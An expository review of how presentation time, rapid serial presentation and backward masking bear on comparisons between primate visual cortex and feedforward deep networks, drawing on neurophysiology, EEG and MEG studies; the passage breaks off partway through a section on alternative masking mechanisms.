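# Presentation time limits in comparisons between brains and deep networks

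## Which times matter when a brain is compared with a network

Vision researchers often compare people and monkeys with deep neural networks, computer programs that learn to name the objects in photographs by passing each image through many layers of simple units. In most of these comparisons, the person or monkey sees each picture for only a fraction of a second, sometimes in a rapid series and sometimes followed immediately by a meaningless pattern. Many researchers have assumed that such a brief glimpse makes the comparison fair because it leaves the brain too little time to use its many loops, which most of the networks lack. Whether this is right depends on several different times, which are easy to confuse.

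In a typical trial, a monkey holds its gaze on a dot for 300 milliseconds (ms). A picture of a bear, set at an odd angle against an unrelated background, then appears for 100 ms. The screen stays blank for another 100 ms, though some experimenters instead show a mask, a pattern meant to cut short the processing of the picture. Then two plain pictures appear, a bear and a dog, and the monkey has up to 1.5 seconds to choose the object it saw by looking at it. In many experiments, electrodes record activity in the monkey's visual cortex throughout the trial.

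The experimenter gives the network the same picture as a grid of numbers. The first layer computes its outputs from the pixels, and each later layer computes from the outputs of the layer before it, until the last layer gives a score for each object. The networks in the early comparisons had seven to nine layers, and no layer sent its outputs back to an earlier one. The picture also has no duration for the network, so the scores for the bear are the same whether the monkey saw it for 20 ms or two seconds.

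### From the eye to inferior temporal cortex

In primates, object recognition relies heavily on the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas running from the back of the brain into the temporal lobe. Signals travel from the retina through the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1), then to V2, V4 and finally the inferior temporal (IT) cortex. A V1 neuron responds to simple features, such as an edge at a certain angle, in one small patch of the visual field. IT neurons respond to more complex combinations of features, and many of them respond more strongly to the same objects even when those objects move or change size.

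Signals pass through the visual areas quickly. *Speed of feedforward and recurrent processing in multilayer networks of integrate-and-fire neurons* (Panzeri, Rolls and colleagues, 2001) reports that the first responses appear in V1 about 40 ms after a picture is shown and in the temporal visual areas after about 80 to 110 ms. *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* (DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust, 2012) gives an average delay of around 10 ms from one area to the next and reports that, by about 100 ms, activity that differs from picture to picture has spread through much of IT. These figures come from monkeys. Comparable signals tend to appear somewhat later in people, whose brains are larger.

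This first wave of activity is the feedforward sweep. It resembles a network's single pass, but the neurons it reaches keep firing and also receive recurrent signals, which travel sideways within an area or back from a later area to an earlier one. Lamme, in *Towards a true neural stance on consciousness* (2006), distinguishes exchanges among the visual areas from wider ones that include frontal and parietal cortex, where signals can carry the influence of attention and the current task. A signal might travel between neighbouring neurons in V4 and back within a few milliseconds, while one that goes to frontal cortex and back has much further to travel.

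Because of these loops, an area's place in the chain isn't enough to tell what kind of processing its activity reflects. *Beyond the feedforward model*, a review of recurrent processing in conscious vision, describes recordings from different layers of monkey V1, the earliest visual area in the cortex. Early responses there come mainly from feedforward input to the middle layers, and later activity reflects feedback that arrives in the layers above and below. So the same small piece of cortex does something close to a feedforward calculation at first and something else shortly afterwards.

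### Five times that are easy to confuse

| Time | What it measures | In the monkey's trial |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure duration | How long the picture stays on the screen | 100 ms |
| Stimulus onset asynchrony (SOA) | From the start of the picture to the start of the next picture or mask | 200 ms, or 100 ms if a mask replaces the blank |
| Recording window | The span after picture onset over which researchers count or average neural activity | Chosen in the analysis, for example 70 to 170 ms |
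| Reaction time | From the start of the picture to the response | More than 200 ms, since the choices appear only then |
| Layers or steps | How many calculations the model performs one after another | About eight, with no length in milliseconds |

The brain continues to process a picture after a 100 ms exposure ends. With the latencies just given, the first IT responses to the bear begin at about the moment the bear leaves the screen. If the effect of its disappearance travels through the visual system as fast as the effect of its appearance did, it reaches V1 at roughly 140 ms and IT at 180 to 210 ms. Until then, IT is still receiving signals that the picture set off, and if the screen stays blank, no new picture displaces them. Loops within and between areas can continue processing the picture well after it has gone.

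Exposure and SOA are equal only when the next image follows without a gap, as in many experiments with rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP), in which pictures replace one another in the same place several or many times a second. Otherwise they can differ greatly. The brain can have more time to process a picture shown for 20 ms and followed by a blank screen than one shown for 80 ms and followed immediately by a mask, because the mask interrupts processing.

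Researchers choose the recording window afterwards, so they can compare a network with earlier or later responses from the same recordings without changing what the animal sees. In an influential early comparison, *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014) showed 1,960 images to two macaques for 100 ms each and averaged the firing from 70 to 170 ms after onset. That window opens just before the feedforward sweep reaches most of IT and closes 70 ms after the image disappears. It includes the first IT responses, but also several tens of milliseconds in which local loops, and perhaps some longer ones, could already have contributed.

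Reaction time includes the time taken to decide and move as well as to see. DiCarlo and colleagues put the shortest reaction times to single pictures at about 250 ms in monkeys and 350 ms in people, both long after the sweep reaches IT. A reaction time therefore sets only an upper limit on how long visual processing took.

A network's number of layers cannot be converted into milliseconds without a further assumption. If each layer is assumed to stand for 10 ms of cortex, an eight-layer network takes 80 ms, which seems about right for IT, but a 100-layer network takes a full second. Counting the steps of a network with loops requires a further assumption too, because a looped network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a deeper network without loops.

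### The argument from speed

The belief that fast vision is mostly feedforward grew out of experiments without deep networks. In *Meaning in visual search*, Potter (1975) showed viewers series of pictures at up to eight per second (125 ms each) and asked them to find a target. Some viewers had seen the target picture beforehand, while others had been given only a name for it, such as "a boat". Those given only a name did as well as the others and were almost as fast. The word "boat" doesn't specify a particular shape or colour to look for, so the viewers must have been recognising what the pictures showed, even at eight per second.

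Potter's result shows that the visual system can keep up with a new picture every 125 ms, but it doesn't show how long each picture takes to process. The system could be handling one picture in IT while the next is already in V1, just as a car plant can turn out a car every minute although each car takes a day to build.

*Speed of processing in the human visual system* (Thorpe, Fize and Marlot, 1996) came closer to timing how long the brain takes to process a single picture. Subjects saw photographs they had never seen before, each for 20 ms, and had to respond only if the photograph contained an animal. They were right about 94% of the time, with a median reaction time of 445 ms. Electrodes on the scalp recorded event-related potentials, the average electrical response of the brain to an event. Over the front of the head, the responses on animal and no-animal trials began to differ roughly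 150 ms after the picture appeared. So at least some of the visual work was complete by 150 ms, almost 300 ms before the median response.

This kind of result might not reflect recognition, because photographs of animals differ from other photographs in colour, texture and layout, and an average over hundreds of trials might pick up those differences. *The power of the feed-forward sweep* (VanRullen, 2007) describes an experiment designed to remove this problem. Subjects looked for animals in one block of trials and for vehicles in the next, so the same animal photographs were targets in one block and non-targets in the other. Subtracting one response from the other cancels whatever depends on the photograph alone. The difference stayed near zero until about 150 ms and then grew, which makes it hard to attribute the early signal to physical differences alone between the sets of pictures.

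The inference from these findings to a feedforward brain goes as follows:

1. Within about 150 ms of a picture's appearance, the human brain can carry a signal that depends on what the picture contains. In monkeys, IT neurons respond selectively after about 100 ms.
2. Up to ten synaptic stages lie between the retina and the high-level temporal cortex, which leaves 10 to 20 ms for each.
3. In so short a time most neurons can fire once at most, and a few can fire twice.
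4. A loop needs extra stages. At the pace of the sweep, which takes about 60 ms from V1 to IT, a signal that ran from IT back to V1 and up again would add some 120 ms.
5. The early signal must therefore rest almost entirely on a single upward pass.

VanRullen describes a simulated four-layer network in which each unit could fire only once, trained only on the order in which its units fired. Strongly driven neurons fire sooner than weakly driven ones, so the order alone preserves much of the image. The network could detect faces, so one spike per neuron can carry enough information for at least a crude form of recognition. This makes the third step less of an obstacle than it looks, although the simulation cannot show that the brain works this way.

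The fourth step is weaker because it assumes that loops are slow. Panzeri and colleagues traced much of that assumption to early models that updated all their neurons together in discrete ticks. Each tick corresponded to perhaps 10 to 30 ms of real time, and a loop needed several ticks to do anything useful. Real neurons change continuously, and some are always so close to firing that a small extra input makes them fire within a few milliseconds. Panzeri and colleagues simulated four layers of spiking neurons in continuous time. When signals only travelled upward, each layer added about 5 ms. When neurons within a layer were also joined by connections that stored learned patterns, each layer needed about 15 ms, which is within the budget of 10 to 20 ms. These loops helped most when the incoming signal was noisy. The simulated network was small and held only ten patterns, so it shows only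 that loops can be this fast, but that is enough to show that a fast response doesn't rule them out. The argument still supports the narrower claim that long loops between distant areas have little time to shape the very first selective responses.

Lamme and Roelfsema (2000), in *The distinct modes of vision offered by feedforward and recurrent processing*, proposed that the feedforward sweep rapidly groups combinations of features for which the visual system is already wired, and that sideways and feedback signals then change what the neurons respond to. On their account, in many cases the features of an object come together under attention, and the object enters consciousness, only after these signals arrive. The account therefore concerns awareness and grouping as much as recognition. A person could correctly answer "animal" from the sweep alone and still need recurrent processing to see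 the animal as one thing against its background. The same neurons take part in both modes, so the modes are distinguished by when and how a neuron is active.

DiCarlo and colleagues define core object recognition as the ability to tell a given object from all others within a viewing time of less than 200 ms, with no advance cue to what it is or where it will appear, and despite changes in its position, size, pose and background. The 200 ms limit roughly matches one short pause between eye movements in everyday behaviour, since primates move their eyes several times a second and each pause lasts some 200 to 500 ms. DiCarlo and colleagues' working hypothesis was that a largely feedforward cascade is enough for core object recognition.

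They hedged the hypothesis more than later users of the term often do. They thought loops between areas were dispensable, but that very fast loops within a small patch of cortex, under 10 ms, were probably an integral part of the first IT response. They also expected feedback to matter for ambiguous images and for searches through heavy clutter, and they thought the right description would depend on the task and the time scale. A feedforward network without these local loops is therefore simpler than the system they described.

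The speed argument also concerns only when the earliest useful signal appears, but core object recognition includes anything a viewer can do after a glimpse of up to 200 ms, even if the answer comes half a second later. A difficult picture may well need processing that an easy one doesn't. So the 100 ms exposure that Cadieu and colleagues chose as relevant to vision within one natural fixation is a good way to stop eye movements from helping, but a much less certain way to stop recurrence.

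In *Going in circles is the way forward*, van Bergen and Kriegeskorte (2020) allow that recurrence may only assist or modulate a computation that is essentially feedforward. The feedforward account of recognition could then stand largely unchanged. They are more excited by the possibility that a recurrent algorithm solves the problem of vision in a fundamentally better way and that the primate visual cortex runs one. A feedforward network would then be the wrong kind of model, however well it scored on images that the brain can process in one pass.

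### Measures of similarity

The following four numerical measures for comparing a brain with a network recur in most experiments on timing, and each captures something different.

Linear decoding tests whether a simple rule can identify an object from a pattern of activity. The researcher counts the spikes at each recording site, multiplies each count by a weight, adds up the results and labels the object a bear if the sum passes a threshold. A computer finds the weights from one set of pictures, and the researcher tests them on others. DiCarlo and colleagues report that with a few hundred IT neurons such a rule comes close to perfect on some tasks, whereas neurons earlier in the ventral stream support it less well. The retina already holds all the visual information that IT will get from the picture, but the format of that information changes on the way to IT, and decoding measures how far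 the change has gone. The same procedure works on the units of a network, so researchers can test IT and a network layer in the same way. Cadieu and colleagues matched the number of sites and the amount of noise, and found that the best networks of the time rivalled IT at telling object categories apart. They added that equal performance did not show whether the two used similar mechanisms.

For choices, the usual measure is d-prime (d′), which separates the ability to tell two things apart from a bias towards one answer. It is the hit rate (saying "animal" when there is one) minus the false-alarm rate (saying "animal" when there is none), after each rate is converted into standard deviations on a normal curve. A viewer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms has a d′ of about 1 − (−1) = 2. Another viewer, who says "animal" on the slightest evidence, has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. This viewer's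 d′ is also about 2, but if half the pictures contain animals, their accuracy is 74%, compared with 84% for the first viewer. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Two observers can have equal d′ and still fail on different pictures, a difference that measures of error consistency detect.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares a brain with a network without matching individual neurons to units. For every pair of pictures, the researcher measures the difference between the patterns of activity they evoke, first in the brain and then in the network. A dog and a wolf might produce nearly the same pattern in IT, and a dog and a car very different ones. A hundred pictures yield 4,950 pairs, and the score is the correlation between the brain's list of differences and the network's. A high score means that the two systems sort the pictures alike, though they may do so by different steps.

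Explained variance is the strictest about individual neurons. The researcher predicts a neuron's response to each picture from a weighted sum of network units, fits the weights on some pictures and correlates prediction with response on the rest. Neurons are noisy, though, and respond somewhat differently each time the same picture appears, so even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1. The standard correction divides the squared correlation, r², by two reliabilities:

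explained variance = r² ÷ (reliability of the response × reliability of the prediction)

Reliability is the expected correlation between two independent repeats of the same measurement. The model's prediction also has a reliability, because its weights are fitted to noisy data. Suppose the prediction and the response have a correlation r of 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.8. The model then explains 0.6² ÷ (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.36 ÷ 0.72, or 50%, of the explainable variance.

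The recording window also affects this calculation. Suppose a researcher switches to a shorter window, which holds fewer spikes, and the reliability of the response drops from 0.8 to 0.45. If r also falls to 0.45, r² is about 0.20, the product is about 0.41, and the explained variance is still 50%. The raw correlation has dropped by a quarter, although the model captures the neuron as well as before. But when a response is very unreliable, the correction divides by a small number, which magnifies every chance error in r², so a late or narrow window can produce scores that are far too high or far too low.

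## How rapid serial presentation limits what is seen and recorded

### Why laboratories use rapid series

Because neurons are noisy, researchers have to show each picture many times and average the responses. Rapid serial visual presentation (RSVP) makes this practical. Cadieu and colleagues showed each of their 1,960 pictures 47 times, for a total of 92,120 presentations. Each presentation lasted 100 ms and was followed by a 100 ms blank, so the viewing took just over five hours. At 3 seconds per picture, it would have taken almost 77 hours.

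Brief exposures also keep eye movements from helping. Cadieu and colleagues limited eye movements further by rewarding their monkeys for looking at a small central dot through six to eight consecutive pictures and discarding any presentation with more than a small eye movement. The monkeys therefore had one fixed view of each picture, much as a network does.

Viewers also have little time to think about any one picture or adopt a strategy for it. Grootswagers, Robinson and Carlson (2019), in *The representational dynamics of visual objects in rapid serial visual processing streams*, asked people to count boats in some series and star shapes in others. Brain responses to the other pictures carried the same information about the pictures' categories whichever people were counting.

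### What people recognise in 100 ms

Cadieu and colleagues checked that people could still do their task at such a short exposure. They recruited viewers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each viewer saw a picture, waited 500 ms and clicked one of seven objects to give its category. The exposure stayed the same within a block of trials and ranged from 25 to 2,000 ms across blocks. In 96,717 responses, mean accuracy was 92.8% at 2,000 ms, about 85% at 100 ms (92% of the 2,000 ms level) and about 76% at 50 ms (82% of that level). Guessing would give about 14%.

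Exposure time affects how people compare with networks. Cadieu and colleagues reported 77% accuracy for the networks on the same pictures, using a simple classifier trained on labelled examples from the set. People were more accurate than the networks at 100 ms and about as accurate at 50 ms, although they had no such training.

The test supports the 100 ms exposure better than it supports the pace of the series, because no mask followed the picture and viewers had half a second before they could answer. The monkeys saw a new picture after 200 ms.

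The average also can't show which pictures became harder to recognise with the shorter exposure. Every picture might have become slightly harder, or a few might have become unrecognisable while most were unaffected. If accuracy fell from 100% to chance on about 170 of the 1,960 pictures and stayed the same on the rest, the average would drop by the same 7 percentage points. Those 170 pictures would be the ones to study to learn what extra processing time does. Some pictures caused errors even at two seconds, such as a car seen from below or an object cut off by the edge of the image.

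### How successive pictures interfere

*The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events* (2021) reports that the cortex can keep responding to an image for up to about a second, even when the image is shown for only 17 ms. If nothing cut these responses short, about five would overlap at five pictures per second, and about 20 at 20 per second.

This overlap affects what electrodes record. When a new picture starts every 200 ms, the window from 70 to 170 ms after one picture starts is also 270 to 370 ms after the previous one started. If the picture order changes at random between series, what remains of the earlier responses tends to average out, although it adds noise. The responses also change over time. Chen, Isik and Bonner (2025) point out in *Unraveling the geometry of neural representational dynamics in rapid visual processing* that decoders can identify a picture for hundreds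 of milliseconds while new ones arrive, but a decoder trained at one moment does not work over the whole period.

Neighbouring pictures can also change the response itself. A picture may weaken or delay the response to the next one (forward masking) or disrupt the response to the one before it (backward masking).

Earlier pictures can also affect responses through adaptation. A neuron that has just fired strongly often responds less for a while, especially to something similar, so the response to a dog might be weaker after a wolf than after a chair. Grootswagers and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they trained a decoder on early responses and tested it on late ones. The decoder did worse than chance, which means the late pattern was partly the reverse of the early one. Adaptation could produce such a reversal, but so could inhibition or the disappearance of the picture, and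 the experiment was not designed to tell these apart. Random ordering also helps here because no picture always follows the same neighbour, but it cannot remove a general loss of responsiveness caused by the whole stream.

Nothing like this happens in a standard network, because its scores for the dog are the same whatever picture came before. According to *Mechanisms of human dynamic object recognition revealed by sequential deep neural networks* (2023), such models still do not fully explain how people recognise objects when what they see keeps changing.

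Pictures also compete for the later stages of processing. In *Discrete and continuous mechanisms of temporal selection in rapid visual streams*, Marti and Dehaene (2017) recorded people searching for a target in a rapid stream of pictures, using magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the weak magnetic fields that brain activity produces outside the head. All the pictures went through the same early processing in parallel. From about 150 ms, responses to several pictures around the target grew stronger in ventral visual areas. Only the pictures that people later reported produced a further, all-or-none response in visual and parietal areas, at around 350 ms.

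### What changes as the rate rises

Grootswagers and colleagues compared two presentation rates using electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages on the scalp. Sixteen people watched 40 series of 200 pictures at five per second, then 40 more at 20 per second, with no gaps between pictures. At both rates, decoders could tell individual pictures apart from about 80 ms after onset and categories from about 100 ms. The statistical evidence favoured no difference between the rates over the first 150 ms. After that, the response was weaker at the faster rate, and most of its information had disappeared by about 300 ms, compared with 500 ms at the slower rate.

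The faster rate also changed what the later response contained. Using RSA, Grootswagers and colleagues found that differences in silhouette and then colour best explained the early responses at both rates. At five pictures per second, the distinction between animate and inanimate emerged last and was strongest at about 400 ms. At 20 per second, this distinction never explained anything beyond what shape, colour and narrower categories did.

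The targets, the boats and stars that people were counting, were an exception. Responses to them differed most from responses to the other pictures at about 500 ms, regardless of the rate. The decoder separated them less accurately at 20 per second (60% at best, against 67%), but the late response was still clear.

In this experiment, pictures in the faster series had both a shorter exposure and a shorter SOA. Robinson, Grootswagers and Carlson (2019) varied the two separately in *The influence of image masking on object representations*. They showed 24 pictures to 20 people under five conditions. In three conditions, the SOA was 200 ms and each picture lasted 50, 100 or 200 ms. In the other two, each picture lasted 50 ms and the SOA was 100 or 50 ms.

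SOA mattered much more than exposure. When Robinson and colleagues decoded the kind of object, accuracy had a first peak at about 120 ms and a larger one at about 200 ms. The first peak was the same at all three SOAs. The second was slightly lower at an SOA of 100 ms than at 200 ms, and much lower at 50 ms. Exposures of 50 and 100 ms gave similar results when the SOA was 200 ms.

Pictures that stayed on the screen for the full 200 ms, until the next one appeared, produced weaker and later responses than briefer ones. Robinson and colleagues think forward masking is the most likely reason. A longer exposure can therefore weaken the recorded response if it removes the gap between pictures. The 100 ms blank in Cadieu and colleagues' series may have reduced this effect, if monkeys resemble people in this respect.

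Mohsenzadeh, Qin and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes*, used much faster series. Seventeen people viewed series of 11 pictures, each shown for 17 or 34 ms, while MEG recorded their brain activity. The sixth picture was one of 12 faces or 12 objects, and the others were all objects. After each series, viewers reported whether they had seen a face. Their d′ was 1.95 at 17 ms and 3.58 at 34 ms, so they detected faces well even at nearly 60 pictures per second. For comparison, the study used MEG responses to the same 24 faces and objects shown alone for 500 ms, with a second between them.

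They then matched the MEG signals at each moment to activity patterns from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which is slow but shows where activity occurs. This gave separate time courses for early visual cortex and IT.

| Time after the picture appeared | Alone, 500 ms | Series, 34 ms each | Series, 17 ms each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual pictures first distinguishable | 28 ms | 64 ms | 70 ms |
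| Individual pictures most distinguishable | 121 ms | 100 ms | 96 ms |
| Faces most distinct from objects | 136 ms | 169 ms | 197 ms |
| Peak in early visual cortex | 104 ms | 87 ms, then 169 ms | 80 ms (a second, at 202 ms, was not significant) |
| Peak in IT | 131 ms | 166 ms | 195 ms |

As the series got faster, the early peak came sooner and the category peak came later. The early peak would come sooner if the next picture cut the response off while it was still growing. The delay in the category peak is harder to explain by a feedforward sweep alone, which should take about the same time at every rate. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues concluded that the brain makes up for a shortened first response with more recurrent processing. The second peak in early visual cortex fits this account, since it came at about the same time as the peak in IT and feedback from IT could have caused it.

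However, the task changed as well as the rate. People looked for faces in the fast series but gave no responses in the slow condition. Some of the late difference between faces and objects might therefore come from recognising a target. Marti and Dehaene similarly found stronger responses around targets from 150 ms. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues consider attention an unlikely explanation because its effects usually appear later.

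The first row of the table is also less reliable than the others. Mohsenzadeh and colleagues took the later onsets in fast series as evidence that local recurrence already affects the earliest responses. But Grootswagers and colleagues point out that a stronger signal rises above the noise sooner even if it begins at the same time. The 28 ms onset (confidence interval 9 to 53 ms) is also earlier than the first V1 responses usually seen in monkeys.

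### Can people grasp meaning at 13 ms per picture?

People's performance at very fast presentation rates has provided an argument for feedforward vision. In *Detecting meaning in RSVP at 13 ms per picture*, Potter, Wyble and colleagues (2013) showed viewers series of six or 12 unfamiliar photographs for 13, 27, 53 or 80 ms each, with no gaps. Viewers had to say whether a series included a picture that matched a name, such as "traffic jam". Half of them read the name before the series and half only afterwards.

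Both groups performed above chance at every speed. The statistics for 13 ms imply a d′ of roughly 0.7 to 1.1 for series of six pictures and 0.4 to 0.5 for series of 12. A viewer with a d′ of 0.7 and no bias would be right about 64% of the time if half the series contained a target. Knowing the name in advance helped considerably at 80 ms in the six-picture series, but not at 13 ms. When viewers said they had seen the target, they could usually tell it apart from another picture that fitted the name equally well.

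Potter and colleagues argued that a signal needs at least 50 ms to travel up through several visual areas and back. At 13 ms per picture, several new pictures have followed the target by then and should have replaced it in the early areas. If recognition depended on this feedback, performance should have collapsed somewhere below 50 ms per picture, but it fell gradually. They took this to support the view that a single upward pass is enough to understand a picture, but accepted that their data could not entirely rule out feedback. Practice may also have helped, since the series got faster from block to block. PsyPost reports that Potter saw this as one reason for the good results.

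The argument works only if each new picture erases the one before it. Maguire and Howe (2016) doubted this because many photographs contain large plain areas, such as sky, that would leave the matching part of the target almost untouched. They ran the six-picture task four times with different masks and 16 new viewers each time, giving the name both before and after the series. When the other pictures were natural scenes, viewers detected the target above chance at 13 ms, as Potter and colleagues had found. Cloudy noise that matched the statistics of natural scenes was an even weaker mask.

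Viewers no longer performed reliably above chance at 13 ms when the masks were overlapping coloured squares, although the evidence that they were only guessing was slight. With masks of densely packed coloured lines, they were at chance at both 13 and 27 ms, and the data favoured pure guessing by about 12 to 1 and 5 to 1, respectively. At 53 ms they could detect the target with any of the four masks.

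At 80 ms, though, lines were a weaker mask than natural scenes, and d′ was 1.19 higher with them. Maguire and Howe suggest that edges interfere most with early areas such as V1, where a target shown for 13 ms is still being processed when the mask arrives, while natural scenes interfere more with later areas that respond to complex objects. The task with line masks may also have been easier because each series contained only one photograph, so viewers did not have to choose among six possible targets. Even so, they failed at 13 and 27 ms.

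These results undermine the claim that people can understand a picture after only 13 ms of processing, but they don't show that recognition needs feedback. A mask strong enough to block feedback might also damage the feedforward signal. Even the lines may take time to stop activity in V1, so V1 may process a target shown for 53 ms for longer than that.

Potter and colleagues' own results also imply that some processing continues after the series. Some viewers did not see the name until 200 ms after the last picture had gone, so they must have kept some record of the pictures. Potter and colleagues suggest that local recurrent networks may briefly hold several pictures at a conceptual level. If so, one upward pass is enough to reach a picture's meaning, but recurrence keeps that meaning available for the answer.

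### Does a rapid series isolate the feedforward sweep?

Even a fast series seems to leave the beginning of the sweep intact. VanRullen reports that when a mask follows a scene after about 30 ms, the first 30 ms of correct responses are almost the same as without a mask, as if the scene's earliest signals stay ahead of the mask's throughout the visual system. In the EEG results, too, the first 100 to 150 ms of the response change little between 5 and 20 pictures per second.

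But some later activity remains. At 20 pictures per second, targets still produce a distinct response half a second after they appear, and at about 30 per second, early visual cortex shows a second peak that may come from feedback. A fast series therefore weakens and shortens recurrent processing, and how much depends on the rate, the neighbouring pictures and the task. It also adds forward masking and adaptation, which are not part of a feedforward pass.

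At the slower rates common in monkey experiments, the next picture may come too late to limit the recorded response. With an SOA of 200 ms and a delay of 80 to 100 ms before signals reach IT, the next picture first affects IT about 280 to 300 ms after the start of the one being measured. Cadieu and colleagues stopped counting spikes at 170 ms, so the next picture could not have interrupted any recurrence in their recordings, though earlier pictures could still have influenced them. To interrupt it, the next picture would have had to start no more than 70 to 90 ms after the one being measured, which requires a rate of at least 11 pictures per second.

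## What a backward mask interrupts

To limit recurrence without the side effects of a rapid series, experimenters show a single picture, follow it with a mask and pause before the next trial. They usually assume that the mask stops recurrent processing of the picture without affecting the feedforward sweep.

### A masked trial, step by step

Suppose a monkey sees a picture and a mask replaces it 30 ms later. If the mask's signals travel as fast as the picture's, and signals take as long to come back down the ventral stream as they took to go up, the trial runs like this:

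| Time after the picture appears | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 ms | The mask replaces the picture |
| 40 ms | The picture's first signals reach V1 |
| 70 ms | The mask's first signals reach V1 |
| 100 ms | The picture's first signals reach IT, and the first feedback leaves IT |
| 130 ms | The mask's first signals reach IT |
| 160 ms | The first feedback from IT reaches V1, which has been responding to the mask for 90 ms |

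The response to the picture stays 30 ms ahead of the response to the mask at every stage, so the front of the feedforward sweep reaches IT undisturbed. But feedback from IT reaches V1 when neurons there are already responding to the mask, so it can no longer combine with the activity the picture caused. From 130 ms, IT is also responding to the mask, so its feedback no longer reflects only the picture.

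Shorter loops can finish before the mask arrives. At 10 ms per step, a signal that goes from V1 to V2 and back returns at 60 ms, 10 ms before the mask. Neighbouring neurons can exchange signals several times in that interval. A loop can complete its first round before the mask arrives only if the round takes less time than the SOA. A mask therefore limits the length of the loops that can contribute, but some recurrence remains even in a well-masked trial.

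The picture's head start over the mask also protects only the earliest part of the feedforward sweep. Without a mask, V1 would have kept sending signals about the picture for more than 30 ms. The mask cuts off this later feedforward input as well as recurrent processing, so a difference between masked and unmasked trials could come from the loss of either.

### What happens in single neurons

Rolls and Tovée (1994), in *Processing speed in the cerebral cortex and the neurophysiology of visual masking*, showed macaques a face for 16 ms while recording from face-selective neurons in the temporal visual cortex. Without a mask, the neurons fired for 200 to 300 ms, more than ten times as long as the face was on the screen. With a mask at an SOA of 20 ms, they fired for only 20 to 30 ms. This is close to the timetable's prediction, since the mask's signals should reach IT 20 ms after the face's.

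Rolls, Tovée and Panzeri (1999), in *The Neurophysiology of Backward Visual Masking*, then measured how many bits of information this short burst carried about which face had appeared. One bit is enough to distinguish two equally likely faces. They analysed 15 neurons, none of which responded to the mask itself, and tested each with two to six faces. By about 150 ms after an unmasked face, a neuron had provided 0.30 bits on average. The average was 0.16 bits with a mask at an SOA of 40 ms and 0.10 bits at 20 ms. If an observer used a neuron's response to distinguish only two faces and erred equally often on both, these amounts would correspond to about 81%, 73% and 68% correct.

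Information fell more steeply than firing. The mask mainly removed the extra spikes that a neuron fired for its preferred face and left the background firing that occurs with any face. Responses also became slightly more variable from trial to trial.

People saw the same faces on the same equipment and had to say which of six had appeared. After correction for guessing, they were right 50% of the time at an SOA of 20 ms and 97% at 40 ms. They could therefore identify nearly every face at an SOA that reduced the information in a single monkey neuron's response by almost half. The comparison is between species, but the results are consistent because a brain can combine evidence from thousands of neurons.

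Kovács, Vogels and Orban (1995) used shapes that neither people nor monkeys could tell apart when masked. Most of the shape-selective IT neurons they recorded still responded differently to different masked shapes, but only briefly. Either the mask interrupted the response or the neuron's response to the mask replaced it. Telling the shapes apart reliably from a single neuron's response required adding up its spikes over time, and the mask left fewer spikes to add.

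These recordings show that the front of the sweep reaches IT, even for pictures the animal cannot identify. They don't show that the mask works by stopping feedback. Kovács and colleagues could explain the loss of perception by the shortage of spikes alone, whatever would have produced the missing spikes. Rolls and Tovée suggested that the mask excites neighbouring cells, which then inhibit the ones responding to the face. They attributed the long response to an unmasked face to a short-term memory within the cortex, and Rolls and colleagues later proposed that connections between nearby cells maintain it. On this view, the mask interrupts mostly local recurrence in IT, through inhibition from neighbouring cells.

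Evidence about longer feedback comes from V1. In *Masking interrupts figure-ground signals in V1* (2002), Lamme, Zipser and Spekreijse had macaques look for a figure that differed from its background only in the orientation of its texture. Experimenters can put exactly the same lines in the small patch that a V1 neuron covers, whether the patch is part of the figure or the background. The neuron's first response depends on the orientation of the lines. Later it fires more strongly if the lines belong to the figure, so by then it must be receiving information from outside that patch.

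The mask left the first response intact but completely removed the later figure-ground signal at intervals where the figure became invisible. *Common-onset masking terminates the temporal evolution of orientation repulsion* (2021) reports that at intermediate intervals this signal was weaker, but the neurons remained as selective for orientation as before. The monkeys showed that they had detected the figure by looking at it, and how well they did so followed the strength of the figure-ground signal more closely than it followed orientation selectivity.

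Lamme and colleagues concluded that the mask selectively interrupts exchanges between V1 and higher areas, because figure-ground signals in V1 depend on feedback. A mask that only made V1 respond less should have reduced both parts of the response. The IT recordings cannot support a conclusion this specific.

### Evidence from human EEG

Fahrenfort and colleagues (2007) found a similar division in people. *Automatic Detection of Orientation Contrast Occurs at Early but Not Earliest Stages* (2018) recounts that a mask disrupted the later part of the EEG response to orientation contrasts and left the earlier part intact. The disrupted later activity arose in early visual areas, and the intact earlier activity arose in higher ones. If the mask had simply damaged the signal on its way up, it should also have disrupted activity in the higher areas, which depend on that signal.

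The 2018 experiments extended this to contrasts that people had no reason to attend to. Between 70 and 110 ms, responses at the back of the head were about the same with and without a mask, and a reliable difference appeared only at around 250 ms. But the masked and unmasked responses came from two separate experiments, so a small early difference could easily have been missed.

According to the review *Probing feedforward and feedback contributions to awareness with visual masking* (2014), V1 recordings with several kinds of mask show that activity before about 100 ms is largely unaffected, and that only later activity is stronger when the viewer reports seeing the target.

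### Other ways a mask could work

A late effect is what one would expect if masks interrupt feedback, but several other mechanisms could produce one too.

The mask might blend with the picture rather than interrupt its processing. Early vision doesn't fully separate very brief events, so a picture and a mask a few hundredths of a second apart might merge like two exposures on one piece of film, and the cortex would never receive a clean picture. If so, masking should be strongest at the shortest SOA, a mask just before the picture should disrupt perception about as much as one just after it, and even the earliest responses should be impaired. The intact first responses in V1 count against blending. So does the finding, which *Visual backward masking* (Hermens and Ernst, 2008) set out to explain, that a mask can be most effective when it follows the picture after a delay. Blending is hardest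 to rule out at SOAs of 20 or 30 ms, which experimenters need to stop the shorter loops.

The mask may instead suppress the feedforward response directly. In *Masking of Figure-Ground Texture and Single Targets by Surround Inhibition*, Supèr and Romeo (2012) built a two-layer network of spiking neurons with no feedback. Each neuron in the second layer received excitation from the matching point in the first layer and inhibition from the area around it. A large uniform background produced enough inhibition to silence the second-layer neurons that responded to it, but a small figure did not, so the network separated figure from ground in a single feedforward pass.

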